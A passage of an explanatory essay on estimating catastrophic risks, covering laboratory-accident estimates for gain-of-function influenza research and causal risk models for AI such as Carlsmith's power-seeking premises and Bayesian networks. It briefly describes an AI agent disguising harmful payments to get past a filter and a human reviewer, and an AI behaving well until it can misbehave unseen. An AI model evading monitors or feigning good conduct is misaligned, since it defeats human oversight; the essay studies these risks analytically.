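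Ignorance can also affect whether to decide now or learn more first. Suppose that rolling a star would ruin you, and you can pay to see the hidden sides before deciding whether to roll. If you already know that the die has two stars, looking is worthless. On Lohn's die, you also estimate the chance of a star at 1/3, but you could find anywhere from one to four stars by looking, so it may be worth paying to look.

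A statistician could express this without Belief and Plausibility by assigning a probability to each possible number of hidden stars. Lohn objects that this requires assumptions she can rarely justify. For instance, if she treats zero, one, two and three hidden stars as equally likely, the chance of rolling a star is 5/12 rather than 1/3. Using Belief and Plausibility avoids that choice, but the funder then needs a decision rule that works with a range.

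High Plausibility could also mislead, because it rises as people know less. Someone who knows nothing about a danger must give it a Plausibility of 1, whether the danger is AI or an alien landing. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a lack of evidence would then be treated as evidence. In ordinary English, "plausible" suggests a fairly good chance, so a minister who hears that extinction is 99.7% plausible will probably misunderstand. Nobody should report that figure without the Belief of 0.1% next to it. Lohn, however, counts the familiarity of the words as an advantage, and quotes praise for the language from Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory.

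Lohn acknowledges most of these limits. He writes that no combination technique is always best, and that the strange and varied results are an important shortcoming. He thinks policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' claims about the strength of the evidence as they are of experts' probabilities. Belief and Plausibility might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. They might instead be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of her claims. He proposes them mainly to help people think and communicate clearly about risk, rather than for their accuracy.

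As of May 2026, Lohn had not yet seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk. His two extra questions would be easy to try, since a survey could ask them alongside the usual request for a probability without using any combination rule. But they would add very little if the answers depended on the wording as heavily as the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI did.

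## Can past accidents and outbreaks fix the risk from engineered pathogens?

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have had accidents, some of which infected people. Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens can start from this record, while no such record exists for human extinction from AI. But two estimates that use this record and appeared six weeks apart differ by a factor of about 40 million.

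Both estimates concern gain-of-function research on influenza, which makes a virus more transmissible or more virulent to study it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, did the ferret experiments that Ord describes. The experiments caused a public dispute, and in January 2012 he and 38 other influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The moratorium lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

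The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch supported the pause. Earlier that year, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had argued that an experiment that endangers human life should go ahead only if its benefits outweigh the danger and can't be achieved by safer means. To apply that test, a funder has to know roughly how great the danger is.

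### Two calculations from one accident record

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, start from accident reports by American laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents. Between 2004 and 2010 these laboratories reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models give a 5% to 60% chance that a transmissible influenza virus would spread out of control from an infected worker. Multiplying the infection rate by this chance gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

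Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimate the deaths. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and they consider fatality rates from 1% to 60%. In a population of seven billion, these rates give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million is probably a misprint for 20 million, since only 20 million fits the article's expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

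Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, uses the same accident reports and the same 5% to 60% range, but adjusts both for conditions in his own laboratory.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year, from the record | 0.2% | 0.014% | 14 times |
| Better containment, equipment and training | No adjustment | Divides by 10 | 10 times |
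| Vaccination of workers | No adjustment | Divides by about 3 | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | Divides by 5 | 5 times |
| Chance that an infection spreads, before adjustment | 5–60% | 5–60% | None |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| The virus spreads less well between people | No adjustment | Divides by 2 | 2 times |
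| Result per laboratory-year | 0.01–0.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 40 million times |

Even at the top of Fouchier's range, his laboratory would cause one infection with onward spread every 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

The two sides' different readings of the accident record account for only a factor of 14 of the gap between their estimates, while four round numbers that Fouchier chose (10, 100, 100 and 2) account for a factor of 200,000. He gives reasons for these numbers. For example, a worker in quarantine would meet at most one person in five days, instead of about 100. But he acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how well each safety measure works.

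### Problems with the inputs

Fouchier gets his lower infection rate by counting only viral infections, of which none were reported. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) object in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that he removed the bacterial infections but kept the years worked by laboratories that study bacteria. He also treated zero infections as fewer than one, but by the 3/*n* rule, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, close to the 0.2% he wanted to replace. The true upper limit is higher because only some of those years involved viruses at biosafety level 3.

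They also say he counted some precautions twice. Many workers in the accident record had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflects those protections. They think drugs and a well-matched vaccine would make an infected worker about 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. Quarantine and drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assume, those two measures cannot reduce the overall chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work on the other nine. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Airtight cabinets in one laboratory don't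 protect people in another who unknowingly receive such material.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. It rests on only four infections, which a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5% could easily produce. They concede that influenza laboratories often have stricter containment than the laboratories in the record. Their 5% to 60% range comes from models rather than past escapes, and people disagree about whether any such escape has happened. Some researchers think a laboratory accident caused the influenza epidemic of 1977. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories had little containment then anyway.

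Fouchier also argues that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well between people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that the experiments were supposed to show which natural viruses threaten people. If the results don't carry over from ferrets, the research is less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics. Fouchier can still claim a more modest benefit, that the research teaches scientists how viruses travel through the air.

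A funder also has to consider every laboratory that does the work. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, gives the chance of at least one infection reaching the community as

*E* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*yn*)

for *n* laboratories over *y* years, where *p* is the yearly chance for one laboratory. For 30 laboratories over ten years, this is 45% if *p* is 0.2%, but only 0.03% if every laboratory is as safe as Fouchier says his is. Klotz then assumes a 10% chance that such an infection starts a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it does. Even with Fouchier's infection rate, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths.

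That calculation combines Fouchier's estimate for infection with a much higher estimate for spread than he accepts. With his highest estimate for spread, the expected toll would be about one death. Better accident reports could show how often workers become infected, but they would do little to show which of these two tolls is closer to the truth.

### The official assessment

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon used fault trees to model accidents, and epidemic models to follow an outbreak from the first infection to global spread. Its staff interviewed laboratory workers, safety professionals and public health practitioners to fill gaps in the literature.

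Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, reported to the government's biosecurity advisory board that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious influenza viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. The analysis also found that a modified virus would pose more pandemic risk than any known natural strain only if it were both as transmissible as a pandemic strain and unusually lethal. Casagrande warned that nobody can convert an increase in transmission between ferrets into a specific increase in transmission between people in a city.

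Gryphon also considered deliberate acts. A theft used to secretly infect a member of the public would be much more likely than an accident to start an outbreak, because laboratory workers have health monitoring and isolation rules. One such event every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all the accidents combined. Most accident-based estimates, including Fouchier's, leave out deliberate acts.

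These results all compare modified viruses with natural ones, or one kind of event with another. The government had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident, and Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, explain why Gryphon could not provide it. Human error was the largest part of the risk, but they found only one source with error rates from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so they took most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Nobody seemed to know how many high-containment laboratories the United States had, either.

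*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) nevertheless credits Gryphon's report with an absolute figure, a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that a US accident with this type of research causes a pandemic. The figure may come from a few pages in the report's final version on how one might support an absolute estimate. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate applied to the 15 laboratories that Klotz counts under the funding pause, the yearly chance would be 0.15% to 1.5%, or 15 to 75 times higher than the figure credited to Gryphon. Fouchier's highest rate, applied to the same laboratories, would give a chance more than 40,000 times lower than the bottom of that range. The figure credited to Gryphon therefore gives some support to Lipsitch and Inglesby's general picture, but suggests their numbers are too high.

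The advisory board drew on Gryphon's work for its recommendations (NSABB, 2016). The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017, with new oversight rules, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The absolute risk was still unknown when the pause ended.

Accident reporting also remained poor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) notes that laboratories had reported incidents to the NIH only sporadically, so many incidents probably went unrecorded. Undetected infections are the worst omissions, because the infected workers go home and could infect others. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *High Risk Research* that the US health department publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of experiments on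 dangerous pathogens. It also found no broad agreement on how far this research has led directly to vaccines.

### What near misses can add

Airlines had a similar reporting problem in 1974, when TWA flight 514 crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. As Ritterson and Casagrande recount, a United Airlines flight had nearly crashed from the same cause a few weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The US aviation regulator then set up a system where people could report even minor mistakes without blame. By about 2015 the accident rate was a third of what it had been in the early 1970s, though not all of the decline was due to reporting, because aircraft and training also improved.

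Ritterson and Casagrande want a similar database for laboratories. It would show which mistakes are common before one of them causes an infection, and it would provide far more data than infections do.

The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo has argued for using near misses to estimate rare risks as well as to prevent accidents. Beard and colleagues build on his argument with an example in which an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.004 chance of hitting the Earth each year. The chance that none hits in 100 years is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. An analyst with a century of data would therefore probably find no impacts, and might conclude that the risk was close to zero.

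Suppose astronomers also counted asteroids of that size that passed within ten Earth radii of the Earth's centre. A circle of that radius has 100 times the area of the Earth's disc, so if we ignore gravity there should be about 100 such passes for every impact. If they counted 40 in the century, they could estimate 0.4 impacts a century, or 0.004 a year. The count would usually vary by chance by no more than about six either way, so the estimate would be fairly good even though no impact had happened.

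Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for laboratory accidents, which also limits bets on them. Reports of torn gloves and needle injuries could show how often workers are exposed, and regular blood tests could show how many exposures lead to infection. But the ratio of infections to pandemics would still have to come from a model. A near miss can also be either reassuring or alarming. If a worker notices a torn glove and isolates herself in time, the incident shows both that gloves tear and that the precautions can work.

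### What survivors cannot observe

Some events are missing from the record because nobody would have survived to record them. Beard and colleagues discuss the resulting bias, an observer selection effect that researchers call the anthropic shadow.

If 1,000 planets each had a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, and another 1,000 each had a 50% chance, about 990 planets in the safer group would still have inhabitants after ten centuries, but only about one in the more dangerous group. Historians on every surviving planet would find the same record of ten centuries without extinction, so they could not tell from it which group their planet belonged to. A historian might argue that her planet is probably in the safer group, because about 990 of the 991 surviving planets are. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound.

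This problem is serious for extinction but much less so for smaller disasters. If a virus had escaped from a laboratory and killed 50 million people, billions would have survived to record it, so the absence of a confirmed case is evidence that disasters of that size are not frequent. But we can infer little from it about a much deadlier pathogen that nobody has yet made.

Disasters that kill most people, but not everyone, are harder to assess because they would leave fewer survivors and perhaps no one able to study what happened. David Manheim examined estimates of natural pandemic risk and concluded that selection effects make it significantly uncertain how the historical pattern relates to present risk. Selection effects matter less for engineered pathogens, because fifty years without an extinction would be weak evidence even without them.

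### From small attacks to enormous ones

Researchers can also estimate the chance of enormous events from the sizes of smaller ones. They often assume a power law, under which events become rarer by a constant factor each time the number of deaths increases tenfold. If an event kills at least *m* people, the chance that it kills at least *x* is

P = (*x*/*m*)^(−*a*)

where *a* is a number that they estimate from past events. For an event with at least 10,000 deaths to reach a billion, the toll has to grow by a factor of 100,000. The chance of that is about 0.3% if *a* is 0.5, but 0.001% if *a* is 1. Both values make huge events rare, but the answers differ by a factor of more than 300.

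For attacks with biological and chemical weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use *a* = 0.5, a value from an earlier study. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 14 in a million. They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year.

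For war they use *a* = 0.41, from data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. This implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and again a 10% chance of extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million per year.

The terrorism estimate seems too high given the data behind it. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite killed anyone. If the power law applies only to fatal attacks, the estimate falls about fortyfold. The exponent also seems to describe all casualties, including injuries, because their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is one by Aum Shinrikyo that killed far fewer than 1,000 people.

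Even small differences in the data or the curve fitted to it can change the estimate enormously. titotal's extrapolation from all terrorist attacks gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction in 50 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism figure is about 70 in a million over the same period, more than 20,000 times higher. Using another kind of curve could change the estimate even more. Beard and colleagues mention a study that assumed deaths in influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, which makes very large events much rarer. If the average pandemic killed 10 million people, the chance of one killing a billion would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 4 in 10⁴⁴.

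Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their estimates conservative because the estimates leave out future technology. A curve based on past attacks reflects what past attackers could do, and biotechnology may soon make small groups much more capable. Better vaccines and disease monitoring could lower the risk. The calculation does not show which effect will be larger.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried two other methods. One used the informal 2008 Oxford survey, whose median of 2% by 2100 is roughly 200 in a million a year. The other started from Gryphon's supposed 0.002% to 0.1%, doubled it for deliberate misuse and quadrupled it for research outside the United States. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives 0.016 to 0.8 in a million a year. Their estimates differ by a factor of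 more than 10,000, though the estimates measure slightly different things. They offer them only as rough guesses for comparing orders of magnitude.

But power laws explain why people worry about events far larger than any on record. With *a* = 0.5, an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare, so the largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that most American deaths from terrorism happened on one day, 11 September 2001. If deaths from engineered pathogens follow the same pattern, most of the expected harm comes from events nobody has observed.

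### When the argument itself may be wrong

Fouchier's one event in 33 billion years is so rare that a mistake in his argument is far more likely than the event. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters. A calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound, but the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical error. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

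P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

The first term is the published estimate, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second covers the cases where it isn't.

Fouchier's highest estimate is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is seriously flawed, and the risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01%, then the possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, more than 30,000 times his estimate. For his figure to dominate the total, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be below about one in three million, and nobody should be that confident given the objections to his inputs.

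Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, as their test case. Before it started, some people feared it might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The chance that a physicist has overlooked something is much greater.

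P(*X*|not *A*), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is difficult to choose. The collider might still be harmless even if the argument for its safety were flawed, and assuming a high risk in such cases can make almost anything look alarming. The assumption in the pathogen example is better grounded, because Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is roughly what remains if Fouchier's adjustments fail. But it is still a judgement, so the formula can show that a tiny estimate is unreliable without showing what the right number is.

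Allowing for error changes a tiny estimate much more than a moderate one. If there is an even chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby are completely wrong and the true risk is zero, their highest figure falls only from 0.1% to 0.05%. A 1% chance of error raised Fouchier's figure by a factor of more than 30,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise write that greater uncertainty about a very small risk usually means greater risk.

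Adding another safety factor to Fouchier's calculation would therefore hardly help. A measure that cut the risk by another factor of 100 would lower his estimate to 3 × 10⁻¹³, but the total risk in the example would stay at about one in a million. A second argument for safety that did not depend on the first would help much more. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both failed would be one in 10,000, and the total risk would fall to about one in 100 million.

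## Can causal models fix the risk from AI?

Analysts have no record for AI like the one from pathogen laboratories, so they have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe another way. They build a causal risk model, which breaks the catastrophe into linked steps and gives each step a probability. A sceptic can then see which step to dispute. But the final probability depends heavily on how the analyst connects the steps and averages people's answers. The answers from one survey of 42 people give estimates from 1.6% to 23%, depending on the calculation.

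### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments. In this invented example, there is a 1% chance each year that the agent attempts a seriously harmful transaction. An automatic filter misses 10% of such attempts, and a human reviewer misses 20%.

An event tree starts with the attempt and branches forward. The filter stops the transaction or lets it through, and then the reviewer does the same. A fault tree starts with the completed transaction and works backward to what must have gone wrong. An AND gate means that the filter and the reviewer both failed. Below it, an OR gate can list alternative causes of a failure, such as an engineer switching the filter off or the filter not recognising the transaction as harmful. If the two failures are independent, either tree gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one harmful transaction in 5,000 years.

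The filter and the reviewer may not fail independently, because an agent that is good at disguising its actions could get past both. A Bayesian network can include this shared cause. The network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.

| | Filter misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is skilled at disguise (20% chance) | 30% | 60% | 18% |
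| Agent is not skilled (80% chance) | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Overall | 10% | 20% | 4% |

The filter and the reviewer are each as reliable as before, but they now fail together 4% of the time instead of 2%, which doubles the risk. Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates after a partial failure. If the filter misses an attempt, the probability that the agent is skilled at disguise rises from 20% to 60%, and the probability that the reviewer will also miss it rises from 20% to 40%.

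Engineers developed fault trees and event trees for machines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first to use both kinds of tree on a large scale. The approach works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Such a list is hard to make for a language model, which accepts almost any request, can make mistakes that look like correct answers, and reaches its outputs by a process its developers cannot follow.

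A reactor also has pumps and valves that somebody designed for a purpose, and engineers can test each type of part. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that nobody designs the parts of an AI model this way, because training fits billions of internal values to data. They looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. Developers cannot yet give firm guarantees for AI models, so they have to rely more on probabilities.

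AI systems that make plans also differ in another way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system with its own objectives might behave well for years to avoid being caught, then misbehave once it could get away with it. An analyst who estimated its failure rate from those years would get too low a figure.

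Some researchers prefer methods that don't divide the problem into failures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines two. Analysts using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis map who is supposed to control what and look for ways an instruction could be unsafe. Those using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method look for danger that builds up through ordinary variation in how people work, without any single failure. Both methods may reveal problems that a tree would leave out, but neither is meant to produce a probability.

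### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
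| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

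Carlsmith called his total of about 5% "highly-unstable". Lowering each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would have reduced the total to 1.8%, and raising each by ten points would have increased it to 12%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had come to think more likely.

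Carlsmith also warned that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the overall probability whatever the subject is. Someone who never goes above 80% can reach at most 26% with six premises and 7% with twelve. Carlsmith added a version with fewer premises to guard against this, though he noted that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

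It is also hard to judge a later premise while assuming the earlier ones are true. To judge the fifth, a reader has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and ask what people there would do. A reader who pictures today's world instead will underestimate how closely the premises are connected.

Power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe if some of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds. But he also suspected that they might be too high, because detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong and most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

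### How the average changes the answer

Alex Bates, a health economist, used Carlsmith's structure in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a similar chain of six steps. The questions assumed that somebody would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. They set no deadline and excluded catastrophes that somebody had deliberately told the AGI to cause.

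The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

Bates then ran a simulation to show how much the answers varied. Each of its 5,000 runs picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. A single low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers cannot make up for it, because even an answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

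Bates summarised the 5,000 results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* values together and takes the *n*th root. Bates applied it to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and converted the result back to a probability, which gave the headline figure of 1.6%.

| Calculation from the same 42 people | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average of their direct estimates | 23.2% |
| Average answer to each question, multiplied | 18.7% |
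| Ordinary mean of the 5,000 results | about 10% |
| Median of the 5,000 results | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the 5,000 results | 1.6% |

When the draws are independent, the ordinary mean of the products should equal the product of the ordinary means, so 18.7% and 10% should match. They differ because Bates apparently also averaged the answers to each question as odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%. Averaging as odds therefore raises the estimate when done before multiplying and lowers it when done afterwards.

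The ordinary mean is the right summary of the simulation for someone deciding how to bet or how much to spend on prevention. Suppose there are 1,000 planets, half with a 20% risk of catastrophe and half with a 0.2% risk. About 101 of them will have a catastrophe, so someone who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should put her risk at 10.1%. The geometric mean is only about 2%. In Bates's own results, the 5% of simulations with a risk of at least 50% add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

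A geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to combine forecasts from people who have seen the same evidence. It is equivalent to Lohn's logarithmic pooling when the experts have equal weight and claim no ignorance. But each of Bates's 5,000 results mixes several people's answers, so none is a forecast that anyone made.

The mixing matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. If a pessimist gives 90% for each of two steps and an optimist gives 10% for each, multiplying each person's own estimates gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Randomly mixing their estimates gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. Bates acknowledges that the method doesn't work if the steps are correlated.

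The structure also assumes only one AGI. If every new system carried an independent 1.6% risk, ten systems would carry a combined risk of about 15%.

Bates considered the spread more important than the 1.6%. If the true risk is either very low or very high, it is very valuable to find out which, and a plan designed for a middling risk may suit neither case. This is a good reason to study the uncertain steps, but it doesn't show that the present risk is 1.6%.

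### Estimating damage from cyberattacks

More recent models mostly deal with smaller harms for which there is some history. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a method that it had tested on cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
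2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the damage that attackers do with little or no help from AI.
4. Choose measurements of what AI can do, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainties into a total.

The expected damage per year is

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

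Suppose that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year. An attempt has three stages with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The baseline cost is $100 million a year. If experts think that an AI model with a certain test score would raise the second stage's success rate to 60%, the yearly cost rises to $150 million. If the AI model also lets each group make 30 attempts a year, the cost rises to $225 million.

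Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. For a probability, the analyst fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from every curve, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. The analyst can then report, for example, a 10% chance that damage will exceed $500 million. This result doesn't depend on choosing between the ordinary and the geometric mean, but it does depend on whether the draws are independent.

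Murray and colleagues run their expert panels with the IDEA procedure, as did the Cambridge horizon scans. They have also experimented with language models as substitute experts, because few people know both AI and a particular danger well. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system the analyst is assessing.

A prediction in dollars can be checked against recorded losses, unlike a claim of "significant risk." If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, its builders know something is wrong. Losses can change for other reasons, and reports of them vary a lot, but this is still a better test than anyone has for the probability of extinction.

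Murray and colleagues also intend the method for loss of control. That looks much harder. Without AI there is no risk of losing control of it, so the baseline is zero and there is nothing to multiply when AI improves. Experts would have to supply nearly every number. Even in cybersecurity, test scores are an uncertain guide to harm.

### A network for risk thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by another team led by Krystal Jackson, objects that many of these thresholds use undefined words such as "meaningful" and treat a model as safe until it crosses a line. Some are more exact, such as the one the AI company Magic set at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack.

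Jackson's team proposes a Bayesian network that would estimate the probability that the risk has crossed a threshold. The network would include what the AI system can do, how attackers behave and how good the defences are. Its final node might have the states low, medium, high and intolerable. When a new test result or report of an attack arrived, the analyst would enter it and the network would update the probability of each state.

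Where data are scarce, the team suggests treating an expert's opinion as a small set of observations. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of some stage at 20%, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 10 cases. If 8 of the next 20 real attempts succeed, the new estimate is (2 + 8)/(10 + 20), or 33%. If the opinion had the weight of 100 cases, the new estimate would be (20 + 8)/(100 + 20), or 23%. A bad opinion is gradually corrected as data come in, but there may be no data for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the estimate then remains the expert's first guess.

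The team prefers networks to fault trees, which are harder to update, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which it says usually needs historical data. That second objection seems overstated, since SaferAI uses expert judgement in its simulations. Networks also quickly become unwieldy. If an effect has *k* possible causes, each present or absent, its table needs 2^*k* rows, or 1,024 for ten causes.

Analysts have used Bayesian networks for ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants, where data are also scarce. These examples are encouraging, but people understand how ships collide much better than why an AI model behaves as it does. Jackson's team accepts that there may not be enough data to tell whether a threshold has been crossed, and that a network cannot be used to decide how much risk people should have to tolerate.

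### Problems without an agreed solution

Jackson and colleagues listed open problems after a workshop with 22 experts. The most basic is that researchers do not agree on which model structure to use. If one group models a danger with an event tree and another uses a Bayesian network, even comparing their results is difficult.

Most models assume that their quantities are independent, usually without a good reason. A model with *n* quantities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so ten quantities have 45 pairs. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. If an attack has five stages and each has an even chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 3% if the stages are independent, but 50% if one underlying ability determines them all. Modeling the correlations would help only if someone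 could estimate them, and the uncertainty in those estimates might outweigh the gain.

A successful attack also leads to better defences, which lead attackers to change their methods. A standard Bayesian network can't represent this feedback directly because its arrows cannot form a loop. An analyst can draw separate nodes for each month, with this month's attacks affecting next month's defences, but then has to estimate many more probabilities. The alternative is to keep the model simple and replace it often, but some participants doubted there were enough people and money for that.

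Researchers can't check a model of AI catastrophe against past events the way insurers check a flood model against records of floods, and few near misses are well documented. But they can test parts of the model. For example, they could run a controlled trial to measure how much an AI system helps novices with one stage in the model, then compare the result with the experts' estimate. If the estimate is wrong, they have reason to doubt the rest of the model, but if it is right, they still don't know whether the model has the correct stages.

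Most models cover only a few of the ways things could go wrong, so participants thought many of the totals were lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. More detail doesn't necessarily help, because a model with many poorly supported numbers may look more accurate than a simple one while being less reliable.

### Using a model without trusting its total

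Jackson and colleagues expect that people will need several models, and recommend comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one safeguard does more good than another, which may be enough to choose between the safeguards. This agreement is good evidence only if the models differ in ways that matter. If both are based on the same experts and the same test scores, they could easily contain the same mistake.

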